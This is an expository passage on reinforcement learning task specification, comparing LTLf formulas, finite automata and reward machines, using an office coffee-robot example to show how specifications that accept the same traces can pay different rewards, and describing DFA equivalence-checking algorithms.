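# When task specifications accept the same traces but pay different rewards: automata, LTLf formulas and reward machines

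## Traces, accepting automata and reward machines

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a robot or a program in a simulated world, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The reward is a number that the agent receives after each action. Somebody has to write the rule that sets the reward, which is awkward for a task with several stages because the right reward depends on what happened earlier. In *Rewarding Behaviors*, Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove describe an agent that should earn a reward for delivering coffee only if somebody had requested it. The delivery looks the same with or without the request, so the two cases differ only in their history.

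Temporal logic formulas and finite automata sort histories into successes and failures. A reward machine assigns a number to every step of a history. Designers often write a formula, convert it to an automaton and then train an agent on a reward machine built from that automaton. They may later want to replace the specification with one that is shorter, or that a program has learned from examples. The old and new specifications can give different rewards even if they pass the natural check, which is whether they agree on which histories count as successes.

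Finite automata have been used to define history-dependent rewards since the 1990s. *Markov decision processes and regular events* (Courcoubetis and Yannakakis, 1998), which followed a 1990 conference paper of the same title, lets the reward of an infinite history depend on which of several automaton-recognisable properties it has. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2018) proposed reward machines in *Using Reward Machines for High-Level Task Specification and Decomposition in Reinforcement Learning*.

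### Labels, traces and formulas

An office robot moves from cell to cell on a grid. It must fetch coffee, bring it to the office and never step on a decoration. Toro Icarte and colleagues used this task in 2018, and it has been a standard example since. The relevant events are picking up coffee (c), reaching the office (o) and stepping on a decoration (d).

A label is the set of named events that hold at one step of the agent's history. Three events allow eight labels in general, but here at most one event occurs per step, which leaves four: {c}, {o}, {d} and the empty label { } for a step on which nothing relevant happens. *LTL and Beyond*, by Camacho, Toro Icarte and colleagues, defines the labelling function as a map from an experience (the state before, the action, the state after) to a set of events. The label omits everything else about the experience, such as the exact cell.

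A trace is a finite sequence of labels, for example { }, {c}, { }, {o}. A trace that also records the reward at each step is a label-reward trace.

LTLf, short for linear temporal logic on finite traces, is a language of formulas that are true or false of a finite trace. De Giacomo and Vardi, in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, define truth position by position, from position 0 to the last. An event holds at a position if the label there contains it, "not" and "and" have their usual meaning, and a formula is true of the whole trace if it holds at position 0. The temporal part then needs one main operator:

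- "φ until ψ" holds at position i if ψ holds at some position j, with j at or after i and no later than the end of the trace, and φ holds at every position from i up to but not including j.
- "eventually φ", written ◇φ, abbreviates "true until φ": φ holds now or at some later position.
- "always φ", written □φ, abbreviates "not eventually not φ": φ holds from now to the end of the trace.

LTLf also has a "next" operator, which the coffee task does not need. De Giacomo and Vardi's informal gloss of "until" reverses its two arguments, but their formal clause has them in the correct order. For example, "not o until c" is true of { }, {c}, {o}. It is false of {o}, {c}, {o}, where the robot visits the office before it has coffee, and of any trace without coffee, because the second argument of "until" must come true at some point.

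The coffee task is the formula

□¬d ∧ ◇(c ∧ ◇o)

or in words: always not d, and eventually c followed by o. The inner "eventually" includes the present step, so with richer labels a single step carrying both c and o would satisfy it. The one-event rule excludes this case and makes the office visit come strictly after the coffee.

Camacho and colleagues add a third clause to the same task, which says that once the robot has coffee, it may reach the office only at the final step of the trace. They add it so that the robot does not earn a second reward for being in the office again. The clause also changes which traces satisfy the formula. For example, {c}, {o}, { } satisfies the two-clause version but not the three-clause one. The definition of success therefore includes a decision about reward. The running example omits the clause to keep the two separate.

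The same temporal logic formula can describe different tasks on infinite sequences and finite traces. On an infinite sequence, "always eventually o" means that the robot returns to the office infinitely often. On a finite trace, as De Giacomo and Vardi point out, the formula is true exactly when o holds at the last position. "Eventually always o" is true under the same condition on a finite trace.

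### The coffee task as an automaton

A deterministic finite automaton (DFA) is a tuple ⟨Q, Σ, q₀, δ, F⟩, where Q is a finite set of states, Σ is the set of input symbols (here the labels), q₀ is the initial state, δ is a function that maps each state and label to the next state, and F ⊆ Q is the set of accepting states. The automaton starts in q₀ and reads the trace one label at a time. It accepts the trace if the state after the last label is in F, and otherwise rejects it. The automaton's accepted language is the set of traces it accepts. Similarly, a formula's accepted language is the set of traces that satisfy it.

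Every LTLf formula can be translated into a DFA that accepts the same language, and De Giacomo, Favorito and colleagues build their constructions on this fact in *Temporal Logic Monitoring Rewards via Transducers*. In the worst case, the translation takes time doubly exponential in the length of the formula. Some DFAs have no equivalent LTLf formula. De Giacomo and Vardi give the example of a two-state DFA that checks whether a trace has even length, a property that LTLf cannot express.

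The coffee formula is far from the worst case, since four states are enough (own construction from the formula). In "start", the robot has no coffee and has broken nothing. In "carrying", it has picked up coffee but not yet reached the office with it. In "delivered", the only accepting state, it has reached the office with the coffee. In "broken", it has stepped on a decoration, and no label leads out of this state. Each row of the table gives the next state for each label.

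| Current state | { } | {c} | {o} | {d} |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | start | carrying | start | broken |
| carrying | carrying | carrying | delivered | broken |
| delivered (accepting) | delivered | delivered | delivered | broken |
| broken | broken | broken | broken | broken |

In the trace { }, {o}, {c}, { }, {o}, the robot wanders, passes through the office without coffee, finds coffee, walks on and reaches the office again. The automaton stays in "start" for two steps, moves to "carrying" on the third, remains there on the fourth and ends in "delivered", so it accepts the trace.

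On the trace {c}, {o}, {d}, the automaton moves to "carrying", then to "delivered", then to "broken", and rejects. The delivery happened, but the formula includes "always not d", which must hold until the end of the trace. The automaton would have accepted the trace if it had ended one step earlier, but as long as the robot keeps moving, a later d can still lead to rejection.

### Reward machines

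A DFA gives a yes or a no once it has read the trace. A Mealy machine has the same kind of states and transitions but gives an output symbol on every transition. Camacho and colleagues write it as ⟨Q, q₀, Σ, R, δ, ρ⟩, where R is a finite set of output symbols and the output function ρ takes the current state and the incoming label to a member of R. There are no accepting states. From a trace of n labels the machine produces n outputs. (A Moore machine, its close relative, attaches outputs to states instead of transitions. It can represent the same input-output behaviour, apart from one extra output before it has read anything.)

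A reward machine is a Mealy machine that reads labels and outputs rewards. In the general form, each output is a function that computes the reward from the environment state, the action and the next state. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) uses this form for a simulated running robot that receives a small penalty on each step for the force it applies to its joints, because the labels don't include that force. In a simple reward machine, each output is a number, so the rewards depend only on the trace. Simple reward machines are therefore the kind to compare with automata, and "reward machine" means this kind from here on.

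The 2018 reward machine for the coffee task has four states, matching those above. It outputs 1 on the transition from "carrying" to "delivered" and 0 on every other transition. On the trace { }, {o}, {c}, { }, {o}, it outputs 0, 0, 0, 0, 1. It has all of the DFA's transitions except the one out of "delivered", so it stays in that state even if the robot breaks a decoration after the delivery.

Definitions vary between papers, and some of the differences matter when comparing machines. In the 2018 definition of a simple machine, the reward depends on the states before and after a transition, while in the later definition it depends on the state before and the label. For example, a robot may wait in "delivered" and sometimes pass through the office. Under the later definition, a machine can reward {o} and not { }, although both labels lead back to "delivered". Under the earlier definition,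 it needs an additional state to do this.

The letter F is also easy to misread. In a DFA it stands for the accepting states, but in the reward machines of the 2020 paper it stands for the terminal states, in which the episode ends. Breaking a decoration leads to a terminal state just as a delivery does, so treating every terminal state as accepting would count broken decorations as successes.

### Policies, returns and the product MDP

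The usual model of the environment is a Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states S, a set of actions A, transition probabilities p(s′ | s, a), a reward function and a discount factor γ, a number above 0 and at most 1. "Markov" means that the next state and the reward depend on the current state and action (and, for the reward, on the state that follows) and on nothing earlier. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. The return of a history is the sum of its rewards, each multiplied by a power of the discount factor:

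G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

An optimal policy maximizes expected return. When γ is below 1, a reward counts for less the later it comes.

Discounting alone can give different returns to histories that a DFA treats alike. In a discussion of how to report results, Toro Icarte and colleagues imagine a task that pays 1 on completion, which one policy finishes in 100 steps and another in 104. The slower policy's return is γ⁴ times the faster policy's, or 66% of it at γ = 0.9 and 41% at γ = 0.8. If this is the coffee task and the robot avoids the decorations, the DFA accepts both histories and does not distinguish between them.

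A reward machine does not fit directly into an MDP whose states are only the cells of the office, because the reward for the same move from the same cell can depend on the past. For example, stepping into the office gives a reward of 1 if the robot has coffee and 0 if it has none. The product MDP solves this by using pairs ⟨s, u⟩ of an environment state s and a machine state u as its states. When the robot takes action a in ⟨s, u⟩, the environment moves to s′ with its usual probability, the labelling function labels that move, and the machine moves from u to the state u′ that its transition function gives for that label. The reward is the machine's output on that transition, which depends only on the current pair and the move, so ordinary learning algorithms apply. Toro Icarte and colleagues observe that a policy has the same expected return in the product as in the original environment with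 the reward machine attached. However, the product can have many more states. A grid of 100 cells and a machine with four states give up to 400 pairs.

This construction makes policies harder to compare, because two reward machines with different states have different product MDPs, and a policy for one is not defined on the other. We can instead compare the policies' behaviour, meaning the action (or the probabilities of actions) that follows each history of the environment. De Giacomo and colleagues show that every policy on the product corresponds to a policy that maps histories to actions, because the history fixes the machine state. A claim that two machines "have the same best policy" must therefore be about these history-based policies.

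### One bit per trace, one number per step

Two specifications are acceptance equivalent if they have the same accepted language, but agents trained on rewards from each can still receive different rewards for the same trace. The accepted language determines only whether each trace is accepted, while a reward machine assigns a number to every step, so a trace of twenty labels has twenty rewards. Getting these rewards from an automaton requires an additional rule for which steps to reward and by how much.

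The rewards also don't always determine whether a trace satisfies the formula. The 2018 reward machine for the coffee task outputs 0, 1, 0 on both {c}, {o}, { } and {c}, {o}, {d} (own calculation), but the formula is true of only one of these traces. An agent that learns from this machine has no reason to avoid decorations once it has delivered the coffee. Whether this matters depends on whether the episode continues after the delivery, which neither the formula nor the machine specifies.

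Two specifications that accept the same traces may still differ in three ways, most directly in their reward values. Alechina and Logan's *Lecture 2* presents a machine for an office task with both coffee and mail that outputs minus infinity when the robot steps on a decoration before completing the task. The machines of Toro Icarte and colleagues output 0 for the same event. A DFA cannot represent this difference, because the run ends in a rejecting state either way.

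The best policy may also differ. Suppose the floor is slippery and the short route to the office runs past a decoration. If breaking the decoration only forfeits the delivery reward, the short route can be worth the risk, because an earlier reward counts for more. If breaking it gives a reward of minus infinity, any policy with a chance of slipping there has an expected return of minus infinity, so the robot should take the detour however long it is.

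Finally, some reward functions are easier to learn from than others that have the same optimal policies, as Toro Icarte and colleagues note. A robot that earns a reward only on delivery receives only zero rewards until it first completes the task by chance, whereas a reward for picking up the coffee gives it something to learn from sooner. Learning can also differ between two machines that output the same rewards on every trace. If one has more states than it needs, an agent that treats each pair ⟨s, u⟩ separately has more pairs to explore before it learns the same behaviour.

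## Turning a formula into a reward machine: the rules for when to pay

A payment rule turns an automaton into a reward machine by specifying which steps earn a reward, how large the reward is and whether failure is penalized. The construction in *LTL and Beyond* is a good place to start because it works for any formulas that have DFAs, and its correctness proof shows what information about a formula a payment rule needs.

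### From formulas to one machine

The construction starts from a reward specification, which is a finite set of pairs

(r₁ : φ₁), …, (rₘ : φₘ)

where each rₖ is a real number and each φₖ is a formula over the named events. Camacho and colleagues define the reward for a trace τ as the sum of the amounts whose formulas are true of it:

R(τ) = Σₖ rₖ · 1(τ satisfies φₖ)

Here 1(…) equals 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. The agent receives R(τ) on the last step of τ. Every step is the last step of the trace so far, so on step i the agent receives the value of R for the first i labels.

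The first stage of the construction converts each formula φₖ into a DFA with transition function δₖ and accepting states Fₖ. The second stage runs all the DFAs side by side. A state of the resulting machine is a tuple q = (q₁, …, qₘ) with one state from each DFA, and the initial state is the tuple of initial states. When a label σ arrives, each component moves according to its own transition function. The output is

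ρ(q, σ) = Σₖ rₖ · 1(δₖ(qₖ, σ) ∈ Fₖ)

so a transition pays rₖ whenever it lands in the accepting set of the k-th DFA. The test applies to the state after the label. The reward therefore arrives on the same step as the event that makes the formula true.

With the single pair (1 : coffee formula), the machine has the four states of the coffee DFA. It outputs 1 when {o} takes it from "carrying" to "delivered". It also outputs 1 on every label that keeps it in "delivered", because those transitions also end in an accepting state.

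Suppose the designer also wants to give a reward of −2 for each step onto a decoration (own example). The second pair is (−2 : always eventually d), whose formula is true exactly when d holds at the last step. Its DFA needs two states, one for "the last label was {d}" and one for everything else. The combined machine has at most 4 × 2 = 8 states, but only five are reachable, because any {d} sends the coffee DFA to "broken". On the trace {c}, {o}, {d} it outputs 0, 1, −2, and with a discount factor of 0.9 the return is 0.9 − 1.62 = −0.72.

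Theorem 2 of the paper bounds the machine's size by the same arithmetic. If the DFAs have n₁, …, nₘ states, the machine has at most n₁ × … × nₘ states and at most 2ᵐ different outputs, one for each subset of the amounts. In the example, the possible outputs are 0, 1, −2 and −1, but −1 never occurs because the coffee formula is false for every trace that ends on a decoration.

Theorem 1 states that the machine and the specification induce the same reward function. Before the last label of any trace τ, each component moves exactly as its DFA would alone. On the last label, the k-th component therefore enters Fₖ if and only if the k-th DFA accepts the whole trace, which happens if and only if τ satisfies φₖ. The machine then outputs the sum of the rₖ whose formulas are true, which is R(τ). Every prefix of a history is itself a trace, so the two agree on every step.

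### Formulas with the same accepted language

The definition of R(τ) uses a formula only to check whether the trace satisfies it. So if φ and φ′ accept the same traces, the pairs (r : φ) and (r : φ′) contribute the same reward at every step of every trace. The DFAs for φ and φ′ may have different numbers of states, but the reward machines built from them are reward-sequence equivalent.

This holds even when the formulas belong to different logics. Camacho and colleagues write their office task once in LTLf and once in PLTL, a temporal logic whose operators refer to earlier steps ("since" and "yesterday" in place of "until" and "next"). In *LTLf/LDLf Non-Markovian Rewards*, Brafman, De Giacomo and Patrizi (2018) convert a past-time formula to a DFA by first replacing each past operator with its future counterpart and building a nondeterministic automaton, which may have several next states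 for one label. They then reverse its arrows, swap its initial and accepting states and convert the result to a DFA. If the two office formulas accept the same traces, an agent cannot tell from its rewards which one the designer wrote.

With a single pair and a non-zero amount, the machine's outputs on all traces also determine the accepted language, except for whether it includes the empty trace. This is because the machine outputs r on exactly those steps where the trace so far satisfies the formula, and it has no output on the empty trace. Two formulas that disagree only about the empty trace therefore give identical rewards. This matters for logics that allow empty traces, such as the version of LDLf (a more expressive relative of LTLf) that Brafman and colleagues use.

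When specifications contain several formula-reward pairs, two of them can give the same rewards on every trace even if their formulas are not equivalent. For example, {(1 : φ), (1 : ψ)} and {(1 : φ or ψ), (1 : φ and ψ)} both give 2 when φ and ψ are both true, 1 when exactly one is true and 0 when neither is (own calculation). Comparing these specifications formula by formula would show a difference that no agent could observe. It is safe to replace one specification with another if every formula has an equivalent partner with the same reward, but a failed match does not show whether the total rewards differ.

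Two specifications that accept the same traces therefore pay the same rewards, as long as both use this payment rule, the same amounts and machines built by this construction. Someone who receives only a formula and the remark that "the agent gets a reward for satisfying it" cannot work out whether the agent earns 1 or 100, or whether it earns the reward once or on every later step. A hand-drawn reward machine specifies the payments but can leave the intended formula unclear. The 2018 coffee machine, for example, has no transition out of "delivered", so its designer may have intended a formula under which breaking a decoration after the delivery does not count.

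### Paying on every accepted prefix

The construction pays whenever the trace so far satisfies the formula. This rule is more than twenty years older than *LTL and Beyond*. Bacchus and colleagues assigned values to temporal logic formulas in 1996, and according to Brafman and colleagues, the agent earned the value of a past-time formula whenever the last state of the history so far satisfied it. The rule suits a past-time logic well because, as *Representing Rewards with PLTL* explains, a past-time formula denotes a set of finite state sequences, and a formula without temporal operators describes only the last state. Paying when the formula is true now therefore extends the ordinary rule for rewarding states to histories.

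Brafman and colleagues keep the rule for LTLf and LDLf. The value of a history is the discounted sum of the rewards for all its prefixes, so the reward for an accepted prefix counts even if the full history is rejected.

Many task formulas stay true once they have become true, so the rule gives the reward again at every later step. In *Non-Markovian Rewards Expressed in LTL* (Camacho, Chen and colleagues, 2018), an assistive robot receives a reward of 100 if its patient takes medication, and does so only after lunch. The automaton for this formula never leaves its accepting state once it gets there. If the patient takes the medication at step 10 of a 20-step episode, the robot receives 100 on each of the last eleven steps, or 1,100 before discounting (own calculation). The paper also gives a formula for designers who want to reward only the first occurrence. It requires that the patient first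 take medication on the last step of the trace.

The same paper shows that the convention can also include how time steps are counted. It splits each time step into three: one in which the environment changes, one in which the automata move and one in which the rewards arrive. To compensate, it replaces the discount factor γ with its cube root, so that three small steps discount a reward as much as one original step. Someone who copies the three-part construction but keeps the original γ will discount rewards by γ³ per original step instead of γ.

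Under the every-prefix rule, the formula sets the payment schedule. Brafman and colleagues list a dozen patterns that include paying at the first step where a goal g holds, paying at every step from g onwards, and paying for g at most once every k steps. "Coffee, then office" could stand for at least three of the schedules in such a list. On the trace {c}, { }, {o}, { }, {o}, they give these rewards (own example, which ignores decorations):

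- 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 if the formula says that an office visit has followed the coffee at some point;
- 0, 0, 1, 0, 1 if it says that the robot is in the office now and had coffee earlier;
- 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 if it says that the robot is in the office now, for the first time since it had coffee.

These formulas have different accepted languages, so an equivalence test would separate them. The English sentence does not.

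### Paying once, through the formula or through the rule

The three-clause office formula in *LTL and Beyond* uses the third schedule. Its third clause uses a symbol, "final", that is true only at the last step of a trace. The clause requires that once the robot has coffee, it is in the office if and only if the step is final. The past-time version by Camacho and colleagues instead requires that the robot is in the office now and did not already have coffee at any earlier office visit.

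The clause works because the payment rule checks the formula on each prefix separately. When the robot first reaches the office with coffee, the trace so far ends there, so "final" is true at that step and the machine pays. One step later, the office visit is no longer the final step, and the formula is false from then on. On the trace { }, {c}, { }, {o}, { }, { }, the three-clause formula gives rewards of 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, and the two-clause formula gives 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 (own calculation).

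A designer can get the same rewards from the two-clause formula by changing the rule to give a reward only the first time the automaton enters an accepting state, as the 2018 coffee machine does. The two approaches are interchangeable in general (own derivation). In any DFA, a designer can redirect every transition that leaves an accepting state, including self-loops, to a new state that rejects forever. The new DFA accepts a trace exactly when the old one accepts it and accepts none of its shorter, non-empty prefixes, provided that the initial state is not accepting. Rewarding every accepted prefix of the new language is then the same as rewarding only the first accepted prefix of the old one. Two specifications can therefore accept different traces and still be reward-sequence equivalent, if one limits the reward to a single time in its formula and the other does so in its rule.

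"First entry" is ambiguous when an automaton can leave its accepting states and come back. The formula "always eventually o" is true whenever the robot is in the office at the last step. A machine that rewards every move from a rejecting to an accepting state outputs 1, 0, 1 on the trace {o}, { }, {o}. A machine that rewards only the first such move outputs 1, 0, 0, and it needs an additional state to record that it has already given the reward (own example). The two rules give the same rewards for the coffee DFA because it can enter "delivered" only once.

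Ending the episode at the first accepted prefix is another way to give the reward only once, but it also rules out any later events, such as a broken decoration. Alechina and Logan's formula for delivering coffee and mail instead requires the robot to remain stopped after it reaches the office, so any further movement fails the task.

### Paying when the episode ends

All the rules so far can reward a trace that ends up violating the formula. A designer who cares only about the complete history can wait until the end and give rₖ if the whole trace satisfies φₖ. Brafman and colleagues observe that the optimal behaviour under this variant may differ from that under the every-prefix rule, because the agent gets no credit for formulas that were true earlier.

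A reward machine that reads only c, o and d cannot follow this rule. For the trace {c}, {o}, it would have to output 1 at the second step, but for {c}, {o}, { } it would have to output 0 at that step, before reading the third label (own argument). The machine needs a signal that the episode is over. Brafman and colleagues add an action "stop", whose only effect is to make a new proposition "done" true, and allow no action after it. They then change each formula φ to "done and φ".

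Two details could cause errors in an implementation (own observations). First, LTLf evaluates a formula from the first position, so a literal "done and φ" would require the episode to be over at the start. The intended condition is that "done" holds at the end. Second, the stop action adds a step. If that step's label contains "done" and none of the task events, the last step of a trace is never an office visit, so the three-clause formula with "final" can never be true and the task never gives a reward.

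Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Specification-Guided Learning of Nash Equilibria with High Social Welfare*, get the same total without an end signal. They study games between several agents with a fixed time limit, where each agent's score is the probability that it satisfies its own specification. To use standard learning algorithms, they need rewards that add up to that score. Their machine outputs +1 when the automaton moves from a rejecting to an accepting state, −1 when it moves back and 0 otherwise. Each −1 cancels an earlier +1, so the running total is 1 when the automaton is in an accepting state and 0 otherwise.

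This cancellation has two conditions. First, the initial state must be rejecting, which is true of the specifications in their paper but not of every formula. For example, a DFA for "always not d" that also accepts the empty trace starts in an accepting state, so a clean run sums to 0 and a run with a broken decoration sums to −1 (own calculation). The difference between success and failure is still 1, but the expected sum no longer equals the probability of success. Second, the discount factor must be 1. With discounting, the −1 counts for less than the earlier +1 it should cancel, so a rejected trace can still have a positive total.

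### Penalising failure

The rules above treat a robot that has failed for good the same as one that has not finished yet. Alechina and Logan separate the two cases with what they call a task completion reward machine. It outputs 0 until it reaches a terminal state, where the episode ends. It then outputs a positive reward, such as 1, if that state is accepting, or a negative reward, such as minus infinity, if it is not.

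*Grounding LTL Tasks in Sub-Symbolic RL Environments for Zero-Shot Generalization* (Pannacci, Fanti and colleagues, 2026) gives the agent +1 when its trace is a good prefix, meaning that the formula will be true however the trace continues. The agent receives −1 on a bad prefix, after which the formula can no longer come true, and 0 otherwise. The paper builds the reward machine from a DFA that recognises the good prefixes, assigning +1 to its accepting states, −1 to its dead states (those from which no accepting state is reachable) and 0 to the rest. The episode must end on +1 or −1, because otherwise the machine would stay in the accepting or dead state and repeat that reward on every later step.

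The two-clause coffee formula does not fit this rule. A delivery is never a good prefix for it, because the robot could still step on a decoration later, so an agent could receive −1 but never +1 (own analysis). Pannacci and colleagues restrict themselves to co-safe formulas, whose truth some finite prefix can always settle. Their tasks with a forbidden event require the agent to avoid it only until the last goal. In the same style, the coffee task would be

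¬d until (c ∧ (¬d until o))

This formula accepts {c}, {o}, {d}, which the two-clause formula rejects. Moving to a good-prefix rule therefore requires changing the accepted language, so the designer should decide whether decorations matter after the delivery.

"Failure" can mean several things. If it means rejection, a rule that penalises failure will penalise the robot at each step before it delivers the coffee, because the DFA rejects every prefix until then. A narrower definition is reaching a dead state, from which no continuation leads to acceptance. This definition depends only on the accepted language. Failure can also mean reaching a terminal state, but that depends on where the designer chooses to end episodes. Two acceptance-equivalent automata will therefore give the same penalties under a rule about dead states, but may give different ones under a rule about terminal states. Code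 that detects failure by searching for rejecting states with a loop on every label can miss dead states. If an automaton has two dead states that lead to each other, the search finds neither of them (own example).

A penalty also gives the agent information that a zero reward does not. Pannacci and colleagues trained a neural network to recognize which event was taking place, using only images and rewards. In their Minecraft-like grid, the network learned faster on tasks with a forbidden event, which they attribute to the negative rewards. They compared different kinds of task under the same reward rule, so the result does not isolate the effect of the penalty.

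### The coffee task under six rules

The table applies these rules to three traces, with a discount factor of 0.9 and a reward of 1 for success (own calculations). Each cell lists the rewards step by step, followed by the return. Every row except the last uses the two-clause coffee formula and continues the episode to the end of the trace. The last row uses the co-safe version of the formula. For the end-of-episode rule, the machine can identify the last label.

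| Payment rule | { }, {c}, { }, {o}, { }, { } | {c}, {o}, {d} | {c}, {d} |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every accepted prefix | 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1; return 1.976 | 0, 1, 0; return 0.9 | 0, 0; return 0 |
| First entry | 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0; return 0.729 | 0, 1, 0; return 0.9 | 0, 0; return 0 |
| End of episode only | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1; return 0.590 | 0, 0, 0; return 0 | 0, 0; return 0 |
| First entry, with a penalty of 1 on reaching a dead state | 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0; return 0.729 | 0, 1, −1; return 0.09 | 0, −1; return −0.9 |
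| +1 on entering an accepting state, −1 on leaving | 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0; return 0.729 | 0, 1, −1; return 0.09 | 0, 0; return 0 |
| +1 on a good prefix, −1 on a bad prefix, then stop | 0, 0, 0, 1; return 0.729 | 0, 1; return 0.9 | 0, −1; return −0.9 |

The two-clause formula accepts the first trace and rejects the other two. The first five rows therefore start from the same accepted language. Even so, they give three different returns for the accepted trace alone, and the largest is more than three times the smallest.

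The first-entry rule gives a higher reward to the rejected trace {c}, {o}, {d} (0.9) than to the accepted trace (0.729), because the robot in the rejected trace delivers two steps sooner and is not penalized for the broken decoration. The end-of-episode rule gives every rejected trace 0, but the robot has to wait until the episode ends for its reward, so longer episodes mean longer waits. If a separate stop action ended the six-step trace, the reward would come on a seventh step and be worth 0.531.

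On the first two traces, the penalty rule and the rule of Jothimurugan and colleagues give identical rewards. They differ on {c}, {d}, where the robot breaks a decoration before it has delivered anything. The second rule gives no penalty there because the automaton never entered an accepting state and so cannot leave one. A few test traces can easily miss this kind of difference, especially if they all include a delivery.

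The size of the penalty also matters. On {c}, {o}, {d}, a penalty of p gives a return of 0.9 − 0.81p, which is negative when p exceeds 1.11. If the decoration breaks at step 20 instead of step 3, the penalty must exceed 6.66 to make the return negative, because discounting shrinks a later penalty more. If episodes have no time limit, no finite penalty makes the return negative for every trace that ends in a broken decoration.

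Minus infinity is large enough, but it causes trouble in Q-learning, the method in Alechina and Logan's lecture. Q-learning keeps an estimate of the return for each state and action and moves it towards each new result by a fraction of the difference between the two. After one failure the estimate is minus infinity, so a second failure requires subtracting minus infinity from minus infinity, which is undefined (own observation). An implementation has to treat this case separately or substitute a large finite number, which belongs in the specification along with the formula.

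## Checking whether two machines accept the same traces and pay the same rewards

To check whether two DFAs accept the same traces, a program can visit every pair of states that they reach on the same trace and check that both states accept or both reject. This is enough because what a DFA does with the rest of a trace depends only on its current state. The check always finishes because there are finitely many pairs. Comparing the DFAs trace by trace might never finish, since a DFA may accept infinitely many traces. The test for reward machines visits pairs in the same way but compares rewards.

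### Searching for a trace that only one DFA accepts

The search takes two DFAs that read the same labels.

1. Start a list with the pair of initial states.
2. Take a pair (p, q) off the list. If one of the two states is accepting and the other is not, stop: the accepted languages differ.
3. Otherwise, work out the next pair (δ₁(p, σ), δ₂(q, σ)) for each label σ, and add it to the list if it has never been there.
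4. If the list runs out, the accepted languages are the same.

Almeida, Moreira and Reis prove in *Testing the Equivalence of Regular Languages* (2009) that two DFAs are equivalent exactly when every pair of states they reach on the same trace is either both accepting or both non-accepting. DFAs with n₁ and n₂ states have at most n₁ × n₂ pairs, so a search through them always ends.

For example, we can compare the four-state coffee DFA with a DFA for the co-safe version of the task, ¬d until (c ∧ (¬d until o)). The co-safe DFA has the same four states, but no label leads out of its "delivered" state. The search reaches five of the sixteen pairs of states (own calculation).

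| State in the two-clause DFA | State in the co-safe DFA | Shortest trace to the pair | Verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| start | start | the empty trace | both reject |
| carrying | carrying | {c} | both reject |
| broken | broken | {d} | both reject |
| delivered | delivered | {c}, {o} | both accept |
| broken | delivered | {c}, {o}, {d} | only the co-safe DFA accepts |

If the program takes pairs off the list in the order it added them, it tries shorter traces before longer ones, so the first disagreement it finds gives a shortest trace on which the machines differ. To recover that trace, the program only has to store with each pair the label and the earlier pair that led to it. The trace is often more useful than the answer "not equivalent" alone, because the designer can examine it and decide which verdict is right.

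*Evaluating Massively Parallel Algorithms for DFA Minimisation, Equivalence Checking and Inclusion Checking* (Heemstra, Martens and Wijs, 2025) describes a variant that tests whether the first DFA's language is contained in the second's. It stops only at pairs where the first DFA accepts and the second rejects. The table has no pair in which only the two-clause DFA accepts, so the co-safe formula accepts every trace that the two-clause formula accepts, as well as others.

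The plain search may examine up to n₁ × n₂ pairs. Hopcroft and Karp published a faster version in 1971. It groups states that must be equivalent if the two DFAs accept the same language. If p matches q and q matches r, then p must match r, so the program doesn't need to examine p and r as a pair. Each new pair merges two groups, and n₁ + n₂ states allow at most n₁ + n₂ − 1 merges. For two DFAs with 1,000 states each, that is at most 1,999 merges instead of up to a million pairs (own calculation). Almeida and colleagues give the running time as O(|Σ|(n₁ + n₂)), where |Σ| is the number of labels. This treats the time to look up a group as constant, although it grows very slowly with the number of states.

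In Almeida and colleagues' pseudocode for the faster version, the list holds one representative of each group instead of the states that the trace reached. The answer is still correct, but the path to a disagreement may not be a trace on which the machines differ (own observation). This matters if the program has to report a trace. Heemstra and colleagues avoid the problem by stating the algorithm with the original pairs. Task specifications with a handful of states don't need the speed, and the plain search is easier to get right.

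The number of labels can matter more than the number of states. If any combination of events can occur at one step, 20 events give 2²⁰ labels, or about a million. *Symbolic Algorithms for Language Equivalence and Kleene Algebra with Tests* (2014) combines the Hopcroft–Karp method with binary decision diagrams, which store functions of many true-or-false variables compactly, so a program doesn't have to check the labels one by one. Both automata must also be deterministic. For nondeterministic automata the problem is PSPACE-complete, and no known algorithm solves it in polynomial time. For two formulas, building the DFAs may therefore take far more computation than comparing them.

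### How long the shortest differing trace can be

If two DFAs with n₁ and n₂ states accept different languages, they disagree on some trace of at most n₁ + n₂ − 2 labels. The proof in *Learning DFAs from Positive Examples Only via Word Counting* (2025) treats the two DFAs as a single automaton with N = n₁ + n₂ states. It puts two states in the same group if they accept the same continuations of at most i labels.

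Two states are in the same group if they agree on every continuation of at most i labels. For i = 0 there are at most two groups, the accepting states and the rejecting states. Raising i by 1 either splits a group or changes nothing. Once a step changes nothing, no later step will split a group, because each longer continuation is one label followed by a continuation that separates no new states. N states can form at most N groups, so splitting ends by i = N − 2. Therefore, if two states, such as the two initial states, disagree on some continuation, they disagree on one of at most N − 2 labels.

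The bound cannot be lowered in general. For example, if a two-state DFA accepts the traces of odd length and a three-state DFA accepts those of length 1, 4, 7 and so on, they agree on lengths 0, 1 and 2 and first disagree at length 3, which is 2 + 3 − 2 (own example). *Joint Inference of Reward Machines and Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Gavran and colleagues, 2019) uses a textbook bound that is one label longer. Counting pairs of states alone gives the generally weaker bound n₁ × n₂ − 1. *Remarks on separating words* (2011) presents this question alongside its inverse, how many states a DFA needs to accept one given word and reject another.

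The bound is useful when one of the specifications is a program that returns verdicts but doesn't reveal its states. Suppose we know that the program behaves like a DFA with at most four states. If it agrees with another four-state DFA on every trace of up to six labels, the two accept the same language. With four possible labels, there are 5,461 such traces. The pair search can prove the same result by checking at most 16 × 4 = 64 transitions (own calculation), but it requires the states and transitions of both automata.

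### The same search on two reward machines

Two reward machines are reward-sequence equivalent if they output the same rewards on every trace. *Online Learning of non-Markovian Reward Models*, by Rens, Raskin and colleagues, uses this definition for a learner that proposes a reward machine and then receives either confirmation or a trace on which the proposal is wrong.

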